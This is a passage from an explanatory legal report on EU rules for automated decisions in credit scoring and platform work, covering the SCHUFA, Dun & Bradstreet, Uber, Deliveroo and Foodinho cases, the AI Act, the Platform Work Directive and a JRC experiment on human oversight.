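- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same three safeguards and require measures against errors and discriminatory effects. In either case, the decision may not use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

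The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "necessary". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators interpreted the word narrowly, saying that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also work. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software for a first selection. The supermarket chain with 3,000 applications would have a weaker argument, since a recruiter could read them all in 100 hours.

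For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a special right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them.

### Who refused OQ's loan

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman, identified as OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets.

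SCHUFA bases a person's credit score partly on how other people repaid their loans. It assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can be an automated decision.

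The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The defence has some merit, since a bank is free to ignore a score, but the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, SCHUFA produces that result automatically, and it significantly affects the borrower.

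The Court also wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower could not demand the special information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a provision of German data protection law could supply one, and it seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

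### How much weight is too much

The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. Its phrase "a determining role" is no more exact, and the finding about "almost all cases" describes what banks did without setting a minimum.

Counting refusals can give a misleading picture of how much a bank relies on credit scores. Suppose one bank receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores and refuses 950. It also checks their income and debts, and would have refused 900 without the score, so the score added 50 refusals. A second bank refuses only 600 out of 1,000, but would have refused 100 without the score, so the score added 500.

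| | Refused | Would have refused without the score | Refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| Second bank | 600 | 100 | 500 |

The first bank's refusals follow the score more closely, but ten times as many people are refused a loan because of the score at the second. If "draws strongly" refers to the score's influence on the bank's decisions, the second bank is the clearer case. A bank could measure this influence by having employees decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score, though few banks will want to produce evidence against themselves or their supplier.

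An agency's duties therefore depend on what its customers do. The same score may count as a decision when one bank relies on it heavily and only as information when another bank does not. An agency that wants to be safe has to either treat every score as a decision or make its customers promise not to rely on it too much, which is at odds with selling scores as reliable.

A credit score still falls under Article 22 if a bank employee looks at every file but nearly always follows the score. This is a better test than asking whether a human took part, because a company can satisfy that test with a nominal review, as some ride-hailing apps have tried to do when closing drivers' accounts. But a borrower who wants to invoke Article 22 has to show how the bank uses scores, without access to its internal workings.

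### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

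This information was no use to CK because it did not explain the refusal and seemed to contradict it. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had received enough. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her.

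The expert's long list included the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency was also to give CK a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

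The CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An agency must give this explanation even if its method is complicated. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

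The judges suggested that one way to do this is to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. They also held that if the Austrian court finds that the good score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differs from the profile that led to the refusal, the company must explain why.

### What an adequate explanation would contain

Suppose an agency calculates a score from three pieces of information, and a phone company refuses anyone with fewer than 600 points. The agency's formula is

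S = 400 + 60 × max(2 − m, 0) + 10 × min(a, 5) + 10 × min(b, 8)

A customer who received only this line would have the whole algorithm and still not know why the phone company turned her down. She would not know what m, a and b stand for, or what the agency had recorded for her. The same calculation is much clearer in a table:

| Information | Rule | Her data | Her points | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
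| Starting value | the same for everyone | – | 400 | 400 |
| Missed payments in three years | 120 points for none, 60 for one, 0 for more | one | 60 | 120 |
| Time at current address | 10 points a year, up to 50 | one year | 10 | 50 |
| Age of bank account | 10 points a year, up to 80 | eight years | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | | 550 | 650 |

An adequate letter could then be quite short:

> Your score is 550, and the phone company requires 600. You lost 60 points for an unpaid €35 bill from March and 40 points because you have lived at your address for only one year. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 610 and passed. With five years at your address but the same unpaid bill, you would have scored 590, which is not enough.

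With this information, she can have the entry corrected and ask for a new decision if the bill belonged to the previous tenant. She could also argue that a €35 bill is weak evidence of whether she will pay €10 a month. She could have done neither if the agency had told her only that it gave her data "equal weighting".

Real scores may use hundreds of inputs that affect one another, so a single letter cannot list every change that would have led to approval, and the agency has to choose which to include. It might tell her about the unpaid bill, which would have made the difference by itself, and leave out the address, which would not. Such a letter would be true, and perhaps good enough for the Court, but she would not learn from it that her address also lowered her score.

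### Who may see the trade secrets

An agency has some reason to worry about such letters, because a competitor who collected a few dozen could reconstruct all of the small score above. Reconstructing a large statistical model would be much harder, so the fear of copying is a weaker reason to withhold explanations in the cases where people need them most.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data where it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a member state may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. If an agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

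The procedure is fair but so slow that few people will see it through over €10 a month. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and even that judgment only told the court in Vienna how to interpret the law.

### The AI Act's version

The AI Act adds two rights to those in the GDPR for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Under Article 26(11), a deployer must tell people that it is using a high-risk system from Annex III to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on such a system's output.

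| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, Article 26(11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides | Those that an Annex III system makes or helps to make |
| Who must provide it | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The deployer | The deployer |
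| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The fact that a high-risk system is in use |
| Must she ask? | Yes | Yes | No |

Article 86 is broader in one important way, because it covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. A borrower does not have to show that her bank draws strongly on the score. But the decision must significantly affect her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

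Article 86 of the AI Act may also reopen the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed, because it covers decisions "taken by the deployer". If an agency runs the AI system and sells only the resulting score, the agency looks like the deployer, but it will say that the bank makes the decision. The bank does make the decision, but it may argue that it only bought the score and does not use the system. A court could hold, as in the SCHUFA case, that the score is itself a decision, although no provision of the AI Act establishes this.

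The duty to inform people that AI is used in decisions about them supports their right to an explanation. A borrower who thinks that a person read her application has no reason to use that right.

Neither right will help anyone before December 2027, and older scoring systems with an unchanged design will be exempt even then. The small score above might never be covered, because it is probably not an AI system if the agency's employees chose the points themselves. The GDPR still applies to it, as does the revised Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) when a lender uses such a score for a consumer loan. Member states were due to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. Under those rules, a borrower can demand an explanation and human review whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so she need not prove that the decision was solely automated.

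### One person's explanation and a whole group

An explanation to one person can expose direct discrimination, because it may list the forbidden factor. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered the case of a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase. The lender's score took account of sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The CJEU later recommended this kind of comparison, which was enough here to show a difference in treatment. The tribunal prohibited the practice.

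Only some factors are unlawful to use in a credit score. If an explanation of CK's score had shown that her date of birth lowered it, she would have had to rely on national law to claim discrimination, because the EU's ban on age discrimination does not cover credit.

With indirect discrimination, a perfect letter may reveal nothing. In the invented score, the rule about time at an address sounds neutral. Suppose that members of an ethnic minority move house more often, perhaps because landlords give them shorter leases, and that the results for 1,000 applicants look like this:

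| | Refused under the present rule | Refused if everyone got 50 points for their address |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (200 people) | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Everyone else (800 people) | 160 (20%) | 144 (18%) |

Without the address rule, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7. The agency would then have to justify the rule, for instance by proving that frequent movers miss more payments. But the customer with 550 points sees none of this in her letter, which gives an unpaid bill as the deciding factor. A shorter letter would not even mention her address.

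The Vienna expert wanted the list of other people's scores only to verify CK's, but it would have come closer to showing such a pattern. If the list had included each person's sex or origin, somebody could have compared the groups. Under the CJEU's judgment, data about other people go first to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the claimant may see to understand her own case, so a judge might hold evidence of discrimination that nobody has asked about.

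People can also pool their explanations. In 2018, the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate their credit reports so that researchers and journalists could study the SCHUFA score. Volunteers are not a random sample, and people with surprising scores are probably more eager to take part, so a gap between ethnic groups among the volunteers may not exist among borrowers in general. Such a gap could still help an equality body decide where to look, but to prove discrimination, the body would need the agency's own data and some estimate of people's ethnic origin.

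### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22, in the same package of digital reforms that led to the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft that member states' governments discussed in May, includes much of the Commission's wording. The article would have said that organisations may make automated decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Since the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions, this would have changed the article's tone more than its legal effect.

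A short addition to the contract exception mattered more. Under it, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission's reason was legal certainty. Under the regulators' narrow reading, a lender that approves small loans online within seconds can't be sure that automation is "necessary", because it could have hired people to decide instead. Customers may also prefer a quick decision to waiting several days.

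Every loan applicant is seeking a contract, so if it no longer matters whether a human could make the decision, a lender could justify nearly any automated refusal by its wish to decide quickly. The regulators' test of whether a less intrusive method would work would then matter much less. The safeguards would remain, but they help only people who contest the result. It is also unclear how much the change would have helped SCHUFA, which has no contract with the borrower.

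Business groups wanted the wider package to go further. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement from June, called for simplification that lets European technology companies build and grow, and urged the Council not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, demanded that any change to the GDPR actually clarify obligations and keep protection high. The new contract exception arguably clarifies obligations but fails to keep protection high.

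In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments seemed to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The May draft did contain a new version of the article, which restored the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and all the safeguards. But one of the draft's recitals kept the Commission's main point, that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the rules, and a bank's lawyers would quote this one. Under the same recital, an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but the recital doesn't include the option of not automating.

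Another part of the package could affect discrimination claims just as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A borrower who asks for her score because she suspects discrimination arguably has such a purpose. The Council's May draft required the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, but one of its examples was a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An agency facing a lawsuit might argue that the borrower's request fits that example. Some governments wanted to lower the burden of proof to "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request is abusive. In June, the Council presidency objected in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026) that this would affect people's rights and did not match the CJEU's recent case law.

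The presidency's list of what the package would simplify in the GDPR did not include Article 22. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the general approach a step in entirely the wrong direction. At the end of June, eight governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech association AAVIT.

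The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl and White both describe how the position would affect AI training, pseudonymised data and cookies, and neither reports a change to Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having lost interest in rewriting the article, but it doesn't show whether the sentence in the May recital survived.

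The European Parliament's committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal. Parliament can start negotiating with the Council only after it agrees its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until they adopt a new law, a bank that wants to automate refusals must show, under the present text, that automating them is necessary.

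## Drivers and riders managed by an app

SCHUFA calculated OQ's credit score automatically, so the judges had no human review to assess. But the ride-hailing company Uber told Dutch courts that two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account for fraud. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether that human review was genuine.

### Two employees in Krakow

Uber and Ola, a similar Indian company, run apps that match drivers with passengers, set fares and can lock drivers out. Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps such drivers obtain their data, brought three cases against the companies on behalf of drivers in Britain and one driver in Portugal.

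One case concerned four drivers whom Uber had permanently banned for alleged fraud. According to Uber's explanation, reported in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then examined each case. Uber said internal protocols required them to consider other facts before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

The lower court believed Uber in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, it noted that the two employees had to agree, and called this "meaningful human intervention". On paper, the procedure was stricter than what the AI Act will require for most high-risk systems. The Act requires two people only when a system identifies someone biometrically at a distance.

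The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati, Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) and the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, this evidence, or the lack of it, decided the matter:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.
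- The team worked remotely in Krakow, had no personal contact with the three drivers and gave them no chance to respond.
- The court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of that conversation.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated and broke Article 22 of the GDPR. The court found it plausible enough that a person had really been involved in the fourth driver's case, because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account.

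The better test of a review is whether it could change the result. An interview with the driver is sensible to look for, but it is only indirect evidence of that, because an employee can listen for twenty minutes and then do what the software proposed. An employee might also clear a driver without calling him, because the route data show that his detour avoided a closed bridge.

The court found that Uber had failed to show what the employees in Krakow did, not that they had done nothing. A company that keeps no record of its reviewers' work can lose such a case even if they worked carefully, so it has a reason to log their work as well as its software's output.

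### Rides, fares and deductions

The other two cases concerned decisions that drivers may barely notice. Taken together, the rulings found these decisions solely automated:

| Company | Decision | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Closing three drivers' accounts for alleged fraud | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
| Uber | Matching drivers with passengers and setting fares | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
| Ola | Allocating rides with the help of "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
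| Ola | Deducting money from one driver's earnings | District Court, 2021 |

Of the cases, the finding on deductions, reported in the AI Incident Database, comes closest to an automatic fine. The legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained.

The Court of Appeal looked at the whole series of rides and fares to judge whether the effect on a driver was "similarly significant", although a single one hardly seems to have such an effect. Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, and together these small decisions determine what the driver earns. The same reasoning would help a woman who receives slightly worse offers than her male colleagues all year, but she would still have to find out that her offers were worse.

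The companies had to tell the drivers which factors their systems considered and, at an aggregate level, how much each counted. Both had invoked trade secrecy. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court thought it neither proportionate nor necessary to withhold everything, because the companies could give partial information without exposing their algorithms.

Metikoš regrets that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. When an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, the person affected has just as much interest in an explanation. Austria's data protection regulator had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, narrowed this gap by treating a score as a decision if someone else draws strongly on it.

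The drivers won, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order to give two of them explanations. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a further €4,000 was accruing each day. The total was small for a company of Uber's size, though large for a dispute over two explanations.

### The €825 million fine

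On 17 August 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator that had fined the finance minister over the childcare benefits, decided to fine Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. It announced the fine on 21 August. News of the fine circulated again in October because the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared on 8 October.

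The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, for 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had closed accounts automatically in three situations:

- temporarily, when the software suspected fraud
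- temporarily, when a driver's customer ratings were too low
- permanently, when the ratings stayed low

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the "complete absence of human intervention" as the reason. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped both violations.

The findings on fraud concern temporary suspensions, whereas the Court of Appeal had considered permanent closures. The regulator did not have to decide whether a review of these suspensions was good enough, because in its view there was none.

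Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent closures, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine is disproportionate (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber says that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. This figure covers one of the years in question and leaves out the suspensions for fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the regulator has not published a number.

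Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of GDPR fines by value.

The drivers get none of this money. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate collective claim, published on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, the claimants argue that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its system decides who gets which ride.

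None of the regulator's findings concerns discrimination, although ratings could easily cause it. If some passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, a minimum rating will shut out more of those drivers, even if the software has no data on anyone's origin. An employee who checks each account before it is closed will see a genuine record of low ratings and may well approve the closure. The procedure would then satisfy Article 22, but the same drivers would still lose their work.

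### How the burden of proof shifts

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out another limit of Article 22, which arguably does not apply when an employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. Equality law applies whether a person or software makes the decision, but proving discrimination is difficult.

Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the equality directives require the defendant to prove that there was none, or that a neutral rule was justified. Neither her suspicion nor the mere fact that she was turned down is enough to shift the burden of proof.

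The EU's Court of Justice developed this rule in cases about opaque decisions by people. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish manufacturer paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for factors such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. Their union presented wage data for 157 workers, which showed that men earned on average 6.85% more than women.

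The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise the women could never win, because they could not show which supplement had caused the gap. The Court added that if an employer's assessments of work quality systematically disadvantage women, the employer must be misusing the criterion, because it is inconceivable that women's work is generally worse. A platform that ranks people by "quality" should find this reasoning hard to rebut.

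*Meister* (2012) concerned an applicant who had no figures at all. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, twice applied to a German company for the same kind of job. Nobody disputed that she was qualified, but the company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. She suspected that the company had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin.

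The Court ruled that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file. However, a national court may treat an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination, alongside others such as her undisputed qualifications and the fact that she was never interviewed. The refusal alone does not shift the burden of proof to the employer.

Applied to an app, *Danfoss* is the more powerful of the two rulings. Suppose a union collects the pay records of several hundred delivery riders, and men turn out to earn 7% more per hour than women. The company pays by an algorithm that nobody outside can understand, so it has to explain the gap. It might produce these figures:

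| | Hours on weekdays (€10 an hour) | Hours on weekend evenings (€14 an hour) | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | €11.20 |
| Men | 50% | 50% | €12.00 |

The company pays women and men the same for the same hours, and the whole difference in pay comes from when they work. It might still have to justify the higher evening rate, since people who look after children in the evening can't earn it, but the larger number of evening orders is a good reason. Traceability helps the company here, because without a record of how its algorithm set the rates, it could not give this answer and would probably lose even if its pay was fair.

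The union first has to get the figures. Riders can request their own data under the GDPR and pool them, which is much of what Worker Info Exchange does. The Court of Appeal rejected Ola's argument that such organised requests abuse data protection law. It also held, as WageIndicator notes, that a PDF is not the structured, machine-readable format the GDPR requires for data that people want to take elsewhere. Pay records supplied as PDFs might have to be retyped before they could be pooled. The EU governments' draft from May 2026 would let organisations refuse some requests connected with litigation, which could make pooling harder again.

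But the equal-pay rules protect workers, and many platforms treat their riders as self-employed. A rider may therefore have to prove that she is an employee before she can rely on *Danfoss*.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

Three Italian trade unions won a case against the delivery company Deliveroo without any pay records. They challenged how its riders in Italy booked their working hours. Every Monday, the app opened the next week's calendar at 11:00 for the riders with the best statistics, at 15:00 for a middle group and at 17:00 for everyone else, who found the best hours gone.

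The statistics measured how reliably a rider turned up for booked sessions and how often he worked on weekend evenings, the busiest times. A rider's measured reliability fell if he cancelled less than 24 hours before a session or did not log in on time.

The unions argued that this punished strikers. A rider who joined a strike at short notice missed a session, dropped in the ranking and got worse hours the following week, just as he would have if he had overslept.

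On 31 December 2020, the Bologna court held that this was indirect discrimination. It applied the rules on the burden of proof and noted that Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm actually worked. Deliveroo could have shown this, since it had the system, unlike the unions.

The court also rejected the idea that the software ignored every rider's reasons for absence. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some riders who had been in an accident and for faults in the app, so it could have done the same for strikes, or for illness and childcare, which the court mentioned too. People at Deliveroo were therefore able to correct the ranking, and had chosen which absences to correct it for.

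Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. It had already stopped using the system in November 2020, so the ruling did not improve any rider's hours.

The unions worked out whom the rule would hurt by reading it, without any logs. This is possible when a ranking depends on two or three known statistics. If a neural network had combined hundreds of statistics, the unions would probably have needed results for strikers and non-strikers.

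The same argument also would not work everywhere. The court treated trade union activity as an expression of "personal beliefs", which Italian law protects. In 2022, the Court of Justice said that EU law's ban on discrimination based on "religion or belief" does not cover trade union beliefs, so riders elsewhere would depend on their own national law. The directives would give firmer support to a claim about absences for disability or childcare.

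### Foodinho's excellence score

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, dealt with a similar ranking in July 2021, when it announced a €2.6 million fine for Foodinho, a delivery company owned by the Spanish platform Glovo. An "excellence score" determined which of Foodinho's roughly 19,000 riders could book hours first. The score depended partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and riders could lose points for turning down orders.

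The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its riders and had given them no way to reach a person, state their case and contest a decision. It ordered the company to check regularly that the system's results were correct and to prevent discriminatory uses of the feedback. This order went further than the Dutch regulator did with Uber. Requiring a person to make deactivation decisions would not have removed any prejudice in the ratings, but checking the results might detect it.

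The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022 and the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. In November 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €5 million against the company, which by then had more than 35,000 riders. It had told Foodinho three years earlier what to change, but it again found automated decisions about shifts and orders without the required safeguards.

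### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, turns much of this case law into explicit duties. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, the directive's rules on algorithms apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This would cover all three kinds of automatic closure in the Uber decision, including the brief ones. Platforms can still let software allocate rides and set pay. A city's dispatch system may make thousands of these decisions an hour, too many for a human to really make each one.

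For those decisions, the directive relies on platforms to supervise the results. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how its automated systems affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to avoid discriminatory decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. This requirement is more direct than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act.

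A platform must also have enough people to do this work, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for overriding a decision. An overseer inside the Dutch benefits office would have needed this protection. But a manager who dislikes an employee's overrides can still quietly give her other tasks, and she would have to show that the overrides were the reason.

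Under Article 11, people can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, which removes the limit that Metikoš criticised. If a platform closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can ask for a review, and the platform must give a reasoned written answer within two weeks. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, so a claimant would no longer depend only on what a court infers from the platform's silence.

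The directive does not specify how much a human must do to "take" a decision. The Amsterdam ruling is the best available guide, and it suggests that the answer depends on what the reviewers know, whether they hear the driver, and whether the company can show cases in which that made a difference. A platform that follows only the directive's wording might hire more reviewers in Krakow without improving their reviews in these respects.

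The equality evaluation also has weaknesses. A rider who works for six months may leave before anyone carries it out. The directive also forbids platforms to use their automated systems to infer people's ethnic origin, health or trade union membership. The ban protects riders from systems that, for example, predict who will strike, but it also rules out an easy way to compare ethnic groups. Platforms usually know a rider's sex, so they can compare the pay and orders of men and women much more easily.

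Member states had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026, but it is not yet clear which of them met the deadline. As Linklaters notes, the requirements include a presumption of employment, which the platform can rebut. This presumption would bring more riders within the equal-pay rules. Spain already had a narrower law from 2021, which presumes that delivery riders are employees and requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions.

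The delay matters because a rider cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until her state has turned it into national law. Before then, she can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for her loss, which is hard for someone who has just lost her income.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(7) of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a new high-risk AI system at work. This duty does not require employers to explain how the system ranks anyone. High-risk systems include those that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, monitor their performance or help decide on dismissal. An app that only offers each order to the nearest rider may therefore fall outside the duty. A platform whose riders are genuinely self-employed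 may also fall outside it, because the platform is not their employer.

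## An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its two reviewers in Krakow had added to what the software had flagged. An experiment can measure this directly by comparing people who get a system's advice with people who decide alone. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran such an experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Germany and Italy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that these professionals did not stop a discriminatory system from influencing who got the job or the loan. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account, and parts of it complicate that result.

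### Real applicants for an artificial job

The JRC wanted real applicants, because professionals may not care whom they choose if they know the applicants are invented. In February 2023 it recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, and gave them two tasks. For the "job", they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and managed 61 sums on average. For the "loan", they decided what they would do if a lender gave them 100 points that grew to 300. They could return any amount or nothing, and on average they returned 108.

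The JRC trained four models on these results to predict who would do well, a "generic" one and a "fair" one for each task. All four used age, education, monthly income and an "interview score", which actually came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used sex and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The recruiters and bankers took part that summer. The JRC gave 460 of them no advice, 474 the advice of a fair model and 477 the advice of a generic one. Each first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, and then chose between two applicants 12 times. This is the example of a generic model's advice in the 2024 paper:

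| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male (++) | Female (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| Overall grade | + | − |

The first row clearly showed that being a woman lowered B's grade. The JRC had also told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. It had told the other group that relying on their system would ensure they did not discriminate.

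The choices had small financial consequences. A recruiter earned four points for every correct sum by one of the people she hired, minus a wage of 100 points paid to the applicant. A banker received the amount that one of his borrowers chose to repay. Each 100 points was worth €4.30. Recruiters earned €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40.

### Advice that hardly anyone followed

Even when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair and the generic systems equally, although the JRC had expected them to follow the fair one more.

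This cost them money. Gaudeul and colleagues compared the applicants whom the deciders chose with those whom the systems recommended:

| | Bankers: points repaid | Recruiters: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Deciders with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic system's own picks | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Deciders with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
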